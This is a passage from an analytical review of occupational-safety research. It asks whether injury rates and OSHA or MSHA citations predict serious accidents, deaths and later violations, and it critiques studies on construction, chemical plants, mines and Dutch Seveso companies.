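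There was weak evidence that plants with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers, about three times the average, were more likely to have an accident that injured someone. If the pattern is real, a very high injury rate is a warning sign, even though ordinary differences in rates predict little. But the pattern could easily be chance. It could also be partly circular, because a worker hurt in a chemical release counts as a recordable injury too. At a plant with 40 workers, one release that injured four of them would add 10 injuries per 100 workers to that year's rate. The injuries and accidents also came from the same five years, so the study could not show that one preceded the other.

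The main limit of Elliott and colleagues' study for this question is that it measured injuries, not violations. An OSHA inspector can cite a plant for failing to test its relief valves, which release excess pressure, long before anyone is hurt. Such a citation covers equipment that injury rates leave out, so the study can't show whether citations predict chemical accidents.

### Injury rates and deaths in construction

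Evidence from construction also casts doubt on injury rates, but for a different reason. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, or about the number per 100 full-time workers a year. It uses monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours from ten construction companies over 15 years.

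They found no discernible association between the injury rate and deaths. They also attributed 96 to 98 percent of the variation in the injury rate to chance, and found that past rates helped to predict later ones only with at least 100 months of data. (They give the total as 3.26 trillion worker-hours. That cannot be right, because it would mean about 11 million full-time workers at each company. With billions instead of trillions it would be about 11,000.)

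Simple arithmetic supports the finding about chance. If a company has one recordable injury in 200,000 hours, its observed rate is 1, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0.18 to 5.66. Even larger companies are hard to tell apart. Hallowell and colleagues compare a company that had 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, with one that had 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The difference could easily be due to chance.

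This weakens one of the best arguments for watching small failures, which is that they are common enough to be used to compare workplaces. At a rate of 1 per 100 workers, a site needs 1,000 workers to have ten recordable injuries a year. Most sites are far smaller, so their yearly figures are weak evidence of how well they are run.

The same noise makes the result for deaths harder to interpret. If monthly injury rates are nearly all chance, they won't track deaths even if badly run firms have more of both. Hallowell and colleagues conclude that injuries and deaths "occur for different reasons", but their result shows only that a company can't use a short run of injury figures to judge its risk of a death. Their finding that 100 months of data have some predictive value suggests lasting differences between firms, which a short record is too noisy to reveal.

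An earlier project looked for a better measure than injury rates. In 2016, the Construction Industry Institute's *Precursors of High-impact, Low-frequency Events, Including Fatalities* reported an analysis of 505 injuries, from first-aid cases to deaths. The researchers used heights, weights and speeds in the injury reports to estimate how much energy was present before each accident. More energy went with worse injuries, and very few deaths or near-fatal injuries involved less than 1,500 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of an average man eight feet above the ground. This helps explain why a count of all injuries is such a poor guide, since many of them involve too little energy to kill anyone, however often they happen. The analysis can't show how likely an accident is, only how badly it is likely to hurt someone, because every case in the sample was an injury.

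The researchers then looked for warning signs, or precursors, in high-energy work. They collected descriptions of 19 jobs, removed the outcomes, and asked a panel of safety experts to predict which jobs had ended in an injury or a near miss. The panel's majority prediction was right in 84 percent of cases. A scorecard based on 16 precursors, including fatigue, schedule pressure, poor planning and a poor safety record, did slightly better on the same cases and was right on all ten new ones.

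These numbers are less impressive than they look, because nine of the ten new cases were near misses, and anyone who predicted a near miss every time would have been right 90 percent of the time. The researchers also report that the precursors of deaths and disabling injuries were statistically indistinguishable from those of high-energy near misses (p = 0.21). But only three cases in total involved a death or disabling injury. A test with so few cases was unlikely to find a difference, so the result is very weak evidence that the precursors are the same.

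The scorecard only partly fits the idea that catastrophes have separate causes. It includes an uncontrolled "line of fire", which concerns a particular hazard, but also fatigue, schedule pressure and a poor safety record, which are general signs of bad management. The project had too few cases to tell which kind of factor mattered more.

### Small failures that involve the same hazard

The ice on the pipes at Longford was a small failure that was easy to interpret. The warm oil had stopped flowing and the metal had become dangerously cold, as happened again a month later. Esso's near-zero injury rate gave no information about that hazard. This suggests a more precise claim than either side usually makes: a small failure predicts a large one when both involve the same hazard. A leak of flammable gas is then a warning of an explosion, while a missing guardrail is a warning of a fatal fall but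 not of an explosion. Rules that tighten requirements on a chemical plant after a release are based on much the same idea.

Injury records do contain some of these warnings. Clay, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Safety & Process Safety*, describe a case from the files of Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. Water pumps failed at a plant, and chlorine flowed backward through the water pipes into a tank open to the surrounding area. Two workers went to investigate the alarm without breathing equipment and were hurt. The operator had carried out several hazard studies without identifying this route for a leak. The regulator investigated because it had received two injury reports, and the operator argued that without the injuries it would not have had to report the leak.

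Another report in the same files describes a worker at a chemical plant who apparently fell from a roof, an accident with no obvious lesson for process safety. In a third case, a whisky distillery lost about 2,000 liters of strong alcohol through a broken sight glass, but the alcohol did not catch fire and nobody was hurt. A simple count of injuries would give the chlorine leak and the fall equal weight and leave out the distillery spill.

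Clay and colleagues also warn that injuries give a distorted picture even of chemical leaks, because someone has to be nearby to get hurt. Injuries draw attention to equipment that people often handle, such as filters, and away from remote pipework and unattended sites. But they partly accept the opposing view, agreeing that badly managed organizations tend to manage many things badly and that a decision about money or staff can affect both everyday safety and process safety.

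Researchers could test the two views against each other at chemical plants with similar hazards. They would separate citations for relief valves, alarms and overdue equipment inspections from those for guardrails and forklifts. If small failures mainly reveal weak management, both groups should predict later releases, but if catastrophes have causes of their own, only the first group should. They would have to sort the citations before looking at the outcomes, because after an explosion it is easy to find some earlier lapse that seems to involve the same hazard.

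The evidence so far is only suggestive. Wright and colleagues found that trains passed signals at danger for similar reasons in accidents and in near misses, which fits the claim because both involved the same hazard. Yorio and Moore found a link between near misses, mostly roof falls, and later deaths, which also fits. But they counted deaths of every kind, so their study can't show that roof falls predict deaths from roof falls.

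Even if the claim is right, the most relevant failures will often be too rare to count at a single site. Britain's regulator receives about 70,000 reports of non-fatal injuries a year across all industries, but Clay and colleagues found only about 450 dangerous occurrences coded as leaks or similar losses of containment over seven years. Citations for process safety could provide some of the missing evidence, because an inspector can find an overdue test at a plant that has never had a leak. But a plant's record will include these citations only if an inspector had the knowledge and time to look for such problems.

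## The view that citations measure inspection, and what they predict once it is allowed for

The number of citations a site receives depends on its inspectors as well as on its own conduct. A simple formula separates the two:

expected citations = inspection effort × share of violations found × true violation rate

Let inspection effort be the hours an inspector spends on site, and the true violation rate be the number of violations the inspector encounters per hour, noticed or not. Suppose two plants comply equally well, with one violation encountered every two hours. Plant A gets a single 8-hour visit from an inspector who notices and cites half of the violations, so it can expect 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2 citations. Plant B gets three visits totaling 40 hours from a stricter inspector who cites 80 percent, so it can expect 40 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16. A third plant has twice the true violation rate but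 gets only a 4-hour visit from the lenient inspector, so it can also expect 2.

Chance makes the record even less reliable. If inspectors find violations at random, a plant that averages two citations will get none about one time in seven, and four or more about as often.

The obvious correction for uneven inspection is to divide citations by inspection hours. Plant A then has 0.25 citations per hour and plant B has 0.4, so the gap shrinks from 8 times to 1.6 times. Plant B still looks worse because its inspector is stricter. MSHA makes a similar correction when it sets penalties. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the rate of S&S violations per inspection hour is also key to how the agency decides whether a mine has a pattern of violations.

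Dividing by hours can also mislead. An inspector who sees trouble may stay longer to document it, so a long inspection is some evidence of a bad site, and dividing by hours discards that evidence. A site also has a limited number of violations to find, so the fortieth hour will usually turn up fewer than the first. This lowers the hourly rate at a thoroughly inspected plant and makes the plant look better than it is.

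A cruder correction is to divide violations by inspections. The trade publication Construction Dive did this for the 30 largest US contractors from 2012 to 2021, and most averaged less than one violation per inspection. Tutor Perini had the highest figure, at 1.5, and objected that initial violations are not an accurate measure of safety. The company has an interest in saying so, but the objection has some merit, because this calculation counts an hour's look at one scaffold the same as a week-long inspection of a whole project.

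### Uneven inspection by OSHA

More than a fifth of OSHA's inspections in fiscal 2025 followed a worker's complaint. Someone at the site had to recognize a hazard, know that OSHA takes complaints and feel safe making one. If the workers at one warehouse complain and those at an equally dangerous warehouse keep quiet, only the first will build up a record. But workers see hazards every day that an inspector may never see, so a complaint is also some evidence of danger. A researcher who has only the number of citations can't tell how much of it reflects danger and how much reflects the workers' willingness to complain.

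Employers can also prompt an inspection by obeying the law, which requires them to tell OSHA when a work injury puts someone in the hospital. Many don't report. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, a Michigan study, lists inspections and uninspected companies among employers identified by the state's injury surveillance. Where the employer had also reported to OSHA, there were 213 inspections and 398 uninspected companies. Where the employer had not reported, there were 130 inspections and 1,497 uninspected companies. Roughly 35 percent of those that reported were inspected, compared with 8 percent of those that did not. These percentages are approximate because one company can have more than one inspection.

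An employer that broke the reporting rule was therefore much less likely to be inspected, and so to be cited for anything else. Industry explains part of the gap. By the same calculation, inspectors visited about 28 percent of the manufacturers but only 7 percent of the farms and similar businesses, and manufacturers made up a much larger share of the companies that reported than of those that didn't. The counts are still misleading, because farms have shorter records for reasons unrelated to how safe they are.

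The size of a site affects both how many violations it has and how it is inspected. A large plant has more machines and people, so there are more violations to find and an inspection takes longer. *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (2006), a study by John Mendeloff and colleagues for the research organization RAND, notes that inspections of smaller workplaces are somewhat less likely to result in a citation, even though these workplaces have more violations per employee. OSHA also exempts workplaces with fewer than 11 workers from its regular planned inspections.

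These lightly inspected workplaces are often the deadliest per worker. In manufacturing from 1992 through 2001, sites with fewer than 20 workers had 8.13 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, and sites with 1,000 or more had 1.10. Logging accounts for some of the difference, but the rates without it were still 4.88 and 1.11. Comparing raw citation counts with death rates across sites of all sizes could therefore easily suggest that citations protect workers, while using the number of deaths could suggest the opposite, since large plants tend to have more citations and more deaths. Neither comparison would show whether badly run plants are more dangerous than well-run plants of the same size.

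The effect of differences between inspectors is harder to isolate, because strict inspectors may work in areas with worse employers. Inspections after a death offer a partial test, since the agency visits because someone died, not because of the site's record. At manufacturing sites with fewer than 20 workers, federal inspectors cited a serious violation after 72 percent of the 654 deaths they investigated, while inspectors in states that run their own programs did so after 60 percent of 469. That difference is too large to be chance, but several of these states have their own standards and use different codes, so the rules may explain part of it. In construction, the gap at the smallest sites was only 4 percentage points.

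In the federal states, inspectors were somewhat more likely to cite a serious violation after a death at a small site than at a large one, but the state-run programs showed no consistent pattern by size. RAND therefore cautions against broad conclusions about whether violations contribute to a larger share of deaths at small sites than at large ones.

### Violations as causes of death

Even an agency with a perfect list of every violation at every workplace could predict few deaths from the violations themselves if most deaths had other causes. In *The Role of OSHA Violations in Serious Workplace Accidents*, Mendeloff (1984) used California's accident investigations to try to measure how many deaths violations contributed to. He found that violations of safety standards had contributed to between 13 and 19 percent of 645 deaths reported to the state's workers' compensation program, or about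 84 to 123 deaths.

A panel of safety engineers then judged that an inspector visiting the day before the accident could have detected about half of the violations. Many violations last only minutes, as when a worker steps into a trench before anyone has shored up its walls. If inspectors had visited every one of these workplaces the day before the accident, they would have found a contributing violation in only about 42 to 61 cases, or 6.5 to 9.5 percent of the deaths.

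If violations predict deaths only by contributing to them, these figures limit how strong the prediction can be. The higher figure is that 9.5 percent of deaths involve detectable violations. If all of those violations were at a tenth of sites, with a tenth of all workers, and the other deaths were spread evenly, these sites would have the 9.5 percent plus a tenth of the remaining 90.5 percent, or about 18.6 percent of all deaths. Their death rate would be about twice that of other sites. If the same violations were spread over half of all sites, the death rate at those sites would be only about 1.2 times as high as at the others. Real inspections happen months or years before an accident, so the true effect should be smaller still.

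The ceiling does not apply to what violations reveal about management, since a missing guard can be a sign of neglect elsewhere in the plant. So if a study found that heavily cited sites had five times the death rate of others, the cited hazards alone could hardly explain the difference. The citations would have to reflect something else, which might be bad management or might just be the site's size or a dangerous line of work.

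Later figures are higher than Mendeloff's, but they cover only the deaths that inspectors investigated. According to RAND, from 1992 through 2001 inspectors cited serious violations in more than 65 percent of the deaths they investigated in construction and manufacturing, about half of those in services, and a little over 40 percent of those in retail trade and finance. In the mid-2000s, inspectors investigated only about a third of all work deaths, because most traffic deaths, homicides and deaths of self-employed people fall outside OSHA's work. If about 60 percent of the investigated deaths involve a serious citation, that is about a fifth of all work deaths, close to the top of Mendeloff's range.

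The link between the cited violation and the death can also be weak. OSHA is supposed to cite violations that contributed to the death, but inspectors don't have to show that the worker would otherwise have lived. For example, inspectors cited a serious violation in 18 percent of deaths from heart or lung failure, excluding electrocution and asphyxia. Some of those violations may have contributed to the deaths, but many were probably just what an inspector finds when looking closely at a workplace.

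Whether an accident kills someone also depends on circumstances that inspectors cannot cite. In a separate analysis of manufacturing, RAND found that workplaces in metropolitan areas had a death rate about 40 percent lower than those elsewhere, possibly because injured workers there are closer to a trauma center. If so, two plants with the same violations and accidents could have different numbers of deaths.

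### Past citations and later deaths at OSHA workplaces

Few researchers have tested whether OSHA citations predict later deaths, partly because OSHA's data have no unique identifier for each workplace. To put together one site's history, a researcher has to match names and addresses that different inspectors may have typed differently. RAND left inspection history out of its analysis because of the work involved.

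Liu, Mendeloff and colleagues made one of the few attempts. Companies often screen contractors before hiring them, and the researchers wanted to know which parts of a contractor's record were worth checking. They tested noncompliance with OSHA standards, a recent death, and the rate of injuries and illnesses that made a worker miss work. They ran 11 analyses, some on national data and some on Pennsylvania data, controlling for industry, employment and trends over time.

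| Past record | Later fatal accidents in construction | Later fatal accidents in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Serious noncompliance | Probably more | No clear predictive value |
| A recent death | Fewer | Probably fewer |
| Lost-workday injury rate | No effect | No clear predictive value |

The construction result is the most direct evidence that OSHA violations predict deaths, but it concerns serious violations, not minor ones. The researchers wrote that serious noncompliance "probably predicts more fatalities" and that the evidence for using it as a predictor is less certain than the evidence on past deaths. With three predictors and 11 analyses, one weak positive result could be due to chance. Inspection effort could also explain part of the result, because a contractor with many large projects under way may receive more inspections, and have more people exposed to falls, than another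 contractor in the same trade with a similar payroll.

The lack of a result in manufacturing is not strong evidence that the industries differ. RAND's data for 1992 through 2001 include 3,867 deaths in manufacturing and 6,583 in construction, and the manufacturing deaths are spread over very different kinds of workplaces, so a modest effect there would be easy to miss.

Most surprisingly, Liu and colleagues found that firms in both industries were less likely to have a death in the two years after an earlier one. If bad management lasts for years and causes most deaths, a past death should make another more likely. They suggest that a death makes a firm pay more attention to safety, and conclude that a recent death should probably not count against a contractor. Injury rates at US underground coal mines followed a similar pattern from 2000 through 2019. They were about 12 percent higher in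 a year when someone died and about 10 percent lower the year after.

Other explanations are less encouraging, especially in construction. After a death, a firm may close, lose contracts or finish the project where the death happened, and with fewer people at work it has fewer chances of another death. Controlling for employment helps only if the employment figures are up to date. Whichever explanation is right, the result makes it harder to treat a past death as a sign of permanently bad management.

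*Research offers you tools & metrics to improve contractor safety* (2009), in the trade magazine ISHN, summarizes a report that seems to come from the same research. According to the summary, injury rates, compliance and deaths all "had predictive value", though how much varied by industry and accident severity. A manager who read only this summary might reject a contractor because of a recent death, but Liu and colleagues found that such contractors were less likely to have another.

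Injury rates predicted later injury rates, at least for firms with more than 50 employees and over three years or less. They may have failed to predict deaths because firms differ in how honestly they record injuries. In ISHN's *Construction fatality report yields surprising results*, Mendeloff commented on a different RAND study. He said that states with few reported injuries but many deaths are probably underreporting injuries. He also said that a higher reported rate can even be a sign of a better safety program, much as hospitals that report more medical errors may just be more honest.

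Figures from California also suggest that small workplaces underreport injuries. Between 1992 and 2001, workplaces with fewer than 20 workers had 52 percent of the reported deaths but only 38 percent of the reported hospitalizations, and deaths are much harder to conceal than injuries. If a firm's recording habits stay the same from year to year, its injury rate in one year will predict the next year's rate very well while containing little information about danger.

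### Violations and injuries at mines

Mines avoid the worst of these problems because the same agency regularly inspects every working mine, but some mines are still inspected more than others. Morantz, Glickman and colleagues (2012), in *Designing a Pilot Program for Strategic Mine Safety and Health Improvements*, found that unionized coal mines had longer, more frequent and more intense inspections than other coal mines, although the difference shrank sharply as mines got larger. Unionized mines also had far fewer traumatic injuries and deaths. Extra inspection should produce extra citations, so a researcher who ignored differences in inspection might find that heavily cited coal mines were safer, when unionization explained both the citations and the safety.

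The main purpose of their project was an algorithm for forecasting injuries, but Morantz and colleagues also made an exploratory comparison of violations and injuries that allowed for inspection hours. They assumed that each mine has a hidden rate of S&S violations, and that an inspector discovers violations at that rate during every hour on site. For each mine and each quarter of the year, they calculated:

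c = log(1 + v) / log(1 + h)

Here v is the number of S&S violations and h is the hours of regular inspection on site. The researchers called c a measure of compliance, but a higher value means worse compliance. A mine with no inspection hours has no value of c, because the denominator is then log(1), which is zero. They intended this, since nobody can know how well an uninspected mine complies, and an ordinary count of violations would have made such a mine look perfect.

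They then compared c with the average rate of traumatic injuries, which they thought mines were less likely to underreport than injuries in general. At small coal mines, the injury rate rose clearly and almost linearly as compliance got worse. At large coal mines and at mines for other minerals, the link was weak and sporadic. Several other measures of compliance gave much the same results.

The result for small coal mines fits the view that violations reveal weak management. One person may run the whole of a small mine, and an inspector can see most of it, so the violations found there may represent the mine fairly well. At a large mine, an inspector sees a smaller share, and different supervisors may be responsible for the violations and the injuries. This is a guess, though, and it doesn't explain the weak results at small mines outside coal.

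The formula also only partly corrects for inspection hours. Suppose an inspector finds 9 violations in 99 hours at one mine and 90 in 990 hours at another. Both mines have one violation per 11 hours, but c is 0.50 for the first and 0.65 for the second. Morantz and colleagues used logarithms to make the distribution less lopsided, not to calculate a true hourly rate. Comparing mines of similar size, whose inspections are more alike, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

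A more serious weakness is that the comparison did not examine whether violations in one period predict injuries in a later one, a test the researchers left for future work. An injury could itself make a mine look less compliant, because it can lead to an investigation, which can lead to citations. As the researchers define the measure, it would include S&S violations from such an investigation but not the investigators' hours, because it counts only regular inspection hours.

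Inspections may also affect the injury figures. Using data from June 2006 through 2010, Morantz and colleagues found that the chance of a reported injury rose for several weeks or months after a regular inspection, especially at underground mines, and then fell. They could not tell whether inspections encouraged workers to report minor injuries or whether people relaxed once the inspector had left. If increased reporting explains the rise, a mine inspected more in a given quarter would tend to have both more citations and more reported injuries, even if it had not become more dangerous.

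The researchers also compared days when an inspector was at a mine with days when none was, and found a higher injury rate on days with an inspector. This is probably because miners get hurt only when the mine is open, which is also when inspectors mostly come. MSHA did not collect data on which days mines operated, so the researchers could not correct for this.

Violations and injuries did not always move together as mines aged, either. Coal mines generally had fewer S&S violations per inspection hour as they got older. Most types of mine eventually had fewer traumatic injuries too, but medium-sized underground coal mines never showed a lasting decline. It would be odd for compliance to improve for decades without safety improving too if both depended mainly on management, but older workings may become physically more dangerous, which could cancel out the benefit of better management.

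More recent figures also suggest a link in coal mining. Across US underground coal mines from 2000 through 2019, each 10 additional S&S violations in a year went with an injury rate about 2 percent higher. At that rate, a mine with 100 more violations than another would have about 22 percent more injuries for its size. This is again a same-year comparison, and it covers injuries, not deaths.

Yorio and colleagues (2014) used each mine's citations in one year to predict its reportable injuries in the next, for 13,241 mines in 2003–2005 and 13,712 in 2006–2010. They excluded citations issued to contractors, whose injuries are not included in the mine's own figures. The average mine received 11 citations a year in the earlier period and 14 in the later one.

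| One more citation of this type | Change in next year's injuries, 2003–2005 | Change in next year's injuries, 2006–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Any citation | −1.5% | −0.2% |
| S&S violation | −0.8% | −0.3% |
| High negligence or reckless disregard | −1.0% | −0.3% |

All these changes are statistically significant, but with so many mines even a trivial effect would be, and the researchers call the effects of total and S&S citations negligible. The effects are also the opposite of what we would expect if citations warned of injuries. The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the view that violations reveal weak management. Inspectors reserve these grades for cases where they think the operator was badly at fault, so if that view were right, these citations should be the best warning of injuries.

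The study is weaker evidence against that view than the table suggests. Its model gave each mine, and each company that controlled mines, its own underlying level of injuries, and also controlled for the mine's injuries in the previous year. If a badly run mine has many citations and many injuries every year, these adjustments can remove much of the association between citations and injuries. The estimate then mainly reflects whether a mine has more injuries after a year with more citations than usual for that mine. The results for past injuries suggest that this happened. In the simplest version of the model, each additional injury in one year went with about 1 percent fewer the next, whereas a comparison of dangerous mines with safe ones would show more injuries the next year at mines that had more the year before.

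Citations may also lead mines to fix problems. A mine with many citations could be more dangerous than other mines when it is inspected but improve afterward, and the two effects could roughly cancel. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* describes research that found fewer violations after inspections that led to orders or larger penalties. Yorio and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that inspectors were correctly citing mines with little motivation to improve safety, but they also thought the results might mean that more citations do little to change a mine's behavior.

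Yorio and colleagues did not control for inspection hours. They hoped that using several years of data would reduce the bias from inspectors' subjective judgments. This is reasonable if inspectors move between mines, but it would not correct for a mine getting longer inspections every year. They found no significant difference by mineral or among MSHA's districts in the relationship between citations and later injuries, which is some reassurance about local inspection practices. The comparison by Morantz and colleagues showed a clear link at small coal mines. Yorio and colleagues found nothing corresponding to it when they used citations to predict the following year's injuries, but they did not look at small coal mines separately.

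## Whether minor violators go on to serious violations

Violations are far more common than deaths, so researchers have more of them to study. Predicting serious violations would also be useful in itself, because an inspector who finds one may prevent an accident.

Several patterns can look like a site getting worse. Suppose an inspector finds oil on a factory floor. If the inspector finds oil there again three years later, the factory has broken the same rule again, which is persistence. If the inspector instead finds a press without a guard, the factory has gone from a minor violation to a serious one, which is escalation. Concentration means that a few sites commit a large share of all violations, whether or not any of them changes over time. Evidence for one pattern is not evidence for the others, since a factory can leave oil on its floor for 20 years without ever removing a guard from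 a press.

### The same rule broken again

Persistent violations appear rare in OSHA's own classifications. In *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues counted 942,193 violations at manufacturing plants from 1992 through 2012 in the 29 states where federal OSHA conducts inspections. OSHA classified 14,020 of them, or 1.5 percent, as repeat violations, and found that an employer had failed to fix an earlier violation in only about one case in 250.

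These figures understate how often violations persist. The total includes violations from first inspections, which can't be repeats. Until 2008, OSHA looked back only three years for an earlier violation. Many later inspections don't cover the part of the plant that had the problem. A complaint inspection usually covers only what the worker complained about, and safety inspectors mostly leave health standards, such as limits on dust, to colleagues trained in industrial hygiene.

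Mendeloff and colleagues therefore measured persistence differently. They chose 91 standards that OSHA often cited and found 23,499 inspections from 1992 through 2002, with 84,827 citations, in which a plant had a serious, willful or repeat violation of at least one of those standards. They then checked whether inspections of the same plant over the next ten years cited the same standard again. They calculated a rate for each standard, and the table gives the median.

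| Later inspections counted | Share that cited the same standard again |
|---|---|
| All | 4.0% |
| Planned inspections only | 5.0% |
| All types, but only safety inspections for safety standards and health inspections for health standards | 5.5% |
| Planned inspections of the matching kind | 7.6% |

The last row is the best measure, because 71 percent of planned inspections cover the whole plant, compared with 10 percent of complaint inspections. Its 7.6 percent is a share of later inspections, while the official 1.5 percent is a share of violations, so the two figures don't show that the true repeat rate is five times the official one. A plant inspected several times also has several chances to be cited again. A rough calculation from the full sample gives about 15 new citations of the same standard for every 100 original ones over the ten years.

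The rates differ greatly among standards. In planned inspections of the matching kind, a third of the standards had rates above 10 percent. The highest was 35.9 percent, for the general rule on machine guards. The rule on keeping dust below its exposure limit came next at 30.9 percent, although that figure is based on only 194 inspections. Requirements to have a written plan had some of the lowest rates, which makes sense because an employer that has written a plan will usually still have it at the next inspection.

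The highest rates are partly due to the breadth of the rules. An inspector might cite the general guarding rule for a woodworking machine one year and for a punch press six years later, and the exposure limits cover many different substances. But narrower rules also had high rates, such as 22.9 percent for the rule on guarding the point where a power press closes.

Repeat-violation rates rose in the first few years, mostly in health inspections, then stayed fairly stable for the rest of the decade. A plant was about as likely to break the rule again nine years later as four years later, so OSHA's three-year limit missed many cases.

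Some of this persistence may come from the inspectors, who read a plant's file before they visit and so know which rules it has broken. The researchers also asked three former senior OSHA officials to rate how often a violation of each standard would injure someone. Plants broke the more hazardous standards more often, though the researchers had expected employers to take the most care with those. In most types of inspection, the violation rate was 9 to 15 percent higher for each extra point on the 3-to-9 scale. Mendeloff and colleagues suspect that inspectors look harder for dangerous violations. Some violations are also easier to see. In Mendeloff's 1984 study, inspectors estimated that they would have spotted more than 80 percent of machine-guarding violations the day before an accident, but only 20 to 50 percent of most other kinds.

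The study followed only plants that OSHA had already cited, so it doesn't directly show how much a past citation raises the chance of another, but its totals allow a crude comparison. The average inspection found about 3.2 serious, willful or repeat violations. Even if all of these had concerned the 91 standards, inspectors would have found violations of the average standard in at most 3.5 percent of inspections. At plants with an earlier citation for the standard, the average was 4.8 percent across all types of inspection. A past citation seems to raise the chance by at least a third, and probably by more, since many violations concerned other standards. But part of the difference arises because plants have different equipment, and a plant without power presses can't break the rules on them.

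One result counts against the idea that plants repeat violations because they neglect rules in general. Mendeloff and colleagues expected a plant to break a rule again more often if it had also received large penalties for other violations at the original inspection, since these suggest poor compliance overall. In planned safety inspections, those penalties made no difference. In planned health inspections and both kinds of complaint inspection, plants with the largest other penalties (roughly $20,000 or more) had repeat violation rates 24 to 80 percent lower than plants with the smallest. These plants may have improved because of the cost, which would hide any tendency to neglect rules.

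### A few companies with many violations

The best data on concentration come from the Netherlands, where companies that hold large amounts of dangerous substances must follow the European Union's Seveso directive on preventing major accidents. Several Dutch agencies inspect these companies together, usually every one to three years depending on the risk. In *Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations*, Kluin, Blokland and colleagues (2025) analyzed 5,975 inspections of 567 companies from 2007 through 2021. Inspectors found 11,079 violations, and 94 percent of the companies had at least one.

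The 11 percent of companies with more than 40 violations had 34 percent of the total. Chance alone would not produce such an uneven distribution. The average was about 20 violations, and if each violation had been equally likely to occur at any company, about 95 percent of companies would have had between 11 and 28.

Inspection effort explains only some of the difference. One company was inspected once and another 47 times, but the companies with more than 40 violations also had more violations per inspection than average. Kluin and colleagues write that these companies received 19.5 percent of the inspections, which would mean 1.7 times the average number of violations per inspection. Their chart shows 12.0 percent, which would mean 2.8 times the average.

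Kluin and colleagues summarize several U.S. studies of whole corporations. Hill and others examined 174 large companies from 1985 through 1988 and found that 11 had more than 10 environmental violations each, so those 11 had at least 121 of the 343 violations, or 35 percent. This is close to the Dutch figure, but it may mostly reflect the size of the corporations.

Simpson, Layana and Galvin studied financial and environmental offenses at 3,385 large companies from 1996 through 2013, and found that 15.4 percent had committed at least one. They divided the companies into three groups by how the frequency of their offenses changed over time. Two groups stayed low throughout, and the third started high and fell steeply. No group rose, which is some evidence against a general tendency to get worse, but this doesn't show whether the offenses became more serious.

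Kluin and colleagues grouped the Dutch companies in a similar way, using a statistical model that sorts companies by how their yearly violations rise or fall. They tried one to nine groups, and seven fitted best.

| Trend in yearly violations, 2007–2021 | Companies | Share of all violations | Violations per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising, but still low | 105 | 5.9% | 0.71 |
| Rising from low to the highest of all | 36 | 10.2% | 2.78 |
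| Steady | 138 | 24.0% | 1.68 |
| Falling from an already low level | 95 | 6.8% | 0.75 |
| Falling from a moderate level | 73 | 14.9% | 1.86 |
| Falling from a high level | 87 | 25.4% | 3.21 |
| Falling from one of the highest levels | 33 | 12.7% | 5.00 |

Only 36 companies, about one in 16, went from few violations to many. More than three quarters of the companies with over 40 violations were in groups with a falling trend, and 13 percent were in the group that rose to the highest level. A regulator who ranked companies by their 15-year totals would therefore mostly pick out companies whose violations had been falling, and give too little weight to a company that had only recently started breaking many rules.

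The falling trends may exaggerate the improvement. Violations per inspection fell from 2.88 in 2008 to 1.71 in 2021, but inspectors were also covering fewer topics on each visit. Violations per topic fell only from 0.36 to 0.33. Because the model used violations per inspection, it could place a company in a falling group because its inspections had become narrower. Chance also plays a part, since a company whose early inspections happened to go badly will usually look better later.

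The seven groups did not differ significantly in type of industry or in the amount of dangerous material on site. Kluin and colleagues had no data on company size, finances or changes of management, so they could not test the most obvious explanations for why some companies got worse and others improved.

### What companies do after a citation

A citation is evidence that a site is badly run and therefore more likely to commit a serious violation later. But the citation can also reduce that risk by giving the employer a reason to improve. The employer has to fix the hazard by a deadline, and OSHA, like EPA, can penalize a repeat violation more heavily.

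If minor citations lead plants to fix their problems, the citations can seem not to predict serious violations even when inspectors cite badly run plants more often. Suppose 200 of 1,000 plants are badly run and have a 30 percent chance of a serious violation at their next inspection, while the other 800 have a 10 percent chance. Inspectors cite 60 percent of the badly run plants and 20 percent of the others for something minor. If nobody repaired anything, 18.6 percent of the 280 cited plants would have a serious violation at the next inspection, compared with 12.2 percent of the 720 uncited plants. If a citation instead led plants to cut their risk by a third, the figure for cited plants would fall to 12.4 percent, almost the same as for uncited plants.

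Manufacturing plants seem to fix many of their violations after an inspection. Mendeloff and colleagues describe research by Gray and Jones, who found about half as many violations at a plant's second inspection as at its first, and little change after that. The pattern held through 2006, but a study of large construction firms found much smaller drops. Even in manufacturing, the drop probably overstates how much plants fixed, because OSHA is more likely to return to plants where it found many violations. Some of those plants were inspected on an unusually bad day and would have had fewer violations the next time anyway.

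Fewer violations don't necessarily mean fewer injuries. In *Inside the Black Box*, Mendeloff and Gray (2005) therefore examined which injuries decline after an inspection. An employer might fix only the cited hazard, follow OSHA's rules better in general, or pay more attention to all kinds of safety. The researchers used data on injuries that kept workers off the job at manufacturing plants from 1992 through 1998, and focused on plants with fewer than 250 workers because their earlier work had found no effect at larger ones.

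In the four years after an inspection with a penalty, injuries from lifting and other exertion fell by about 10 percent, even though OSHA has no standard on lifting. Injuries from getting caught in equipment, which many OSHA standards address, did not fall significantly. This supports part of the weak-management view. If a fine for another hazard reduces lifting injuries, the same managers probably influence both hazards.

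A less favorable explanation is that employers may have given injured workers light duties instead of time off, which would remove those injuries from the count. Mendeloff and Gray could not rule out this explanation, and they think such reassignment is easier with less serious injuries.

They also compared citations for five common standards. Citing a plant under the general rule on protective equipment, such as goggles and gloves, was associated with about 25 percent fewer eye abrasions and about 25 percent fewer caught-in injuries by the third year after the inspection year. Citing it under the general rule on machine guards did not reduce injuries from getting caught in machinery. Plants also broke the machine-guard rule again more often than any other rule in the later study of repeat violations. Employers may guard only the machine the inspector saw, which would explain both results.

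With five standards and eight types of injury, a few significant results could be due to chance. The link between guarding citations and fewer falls from a height probably was, because machine guards don't prevent such falls. The finding on protective equipment is more credible, because *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2010) also found that citations for protective equipment did the most to prevent injuries.

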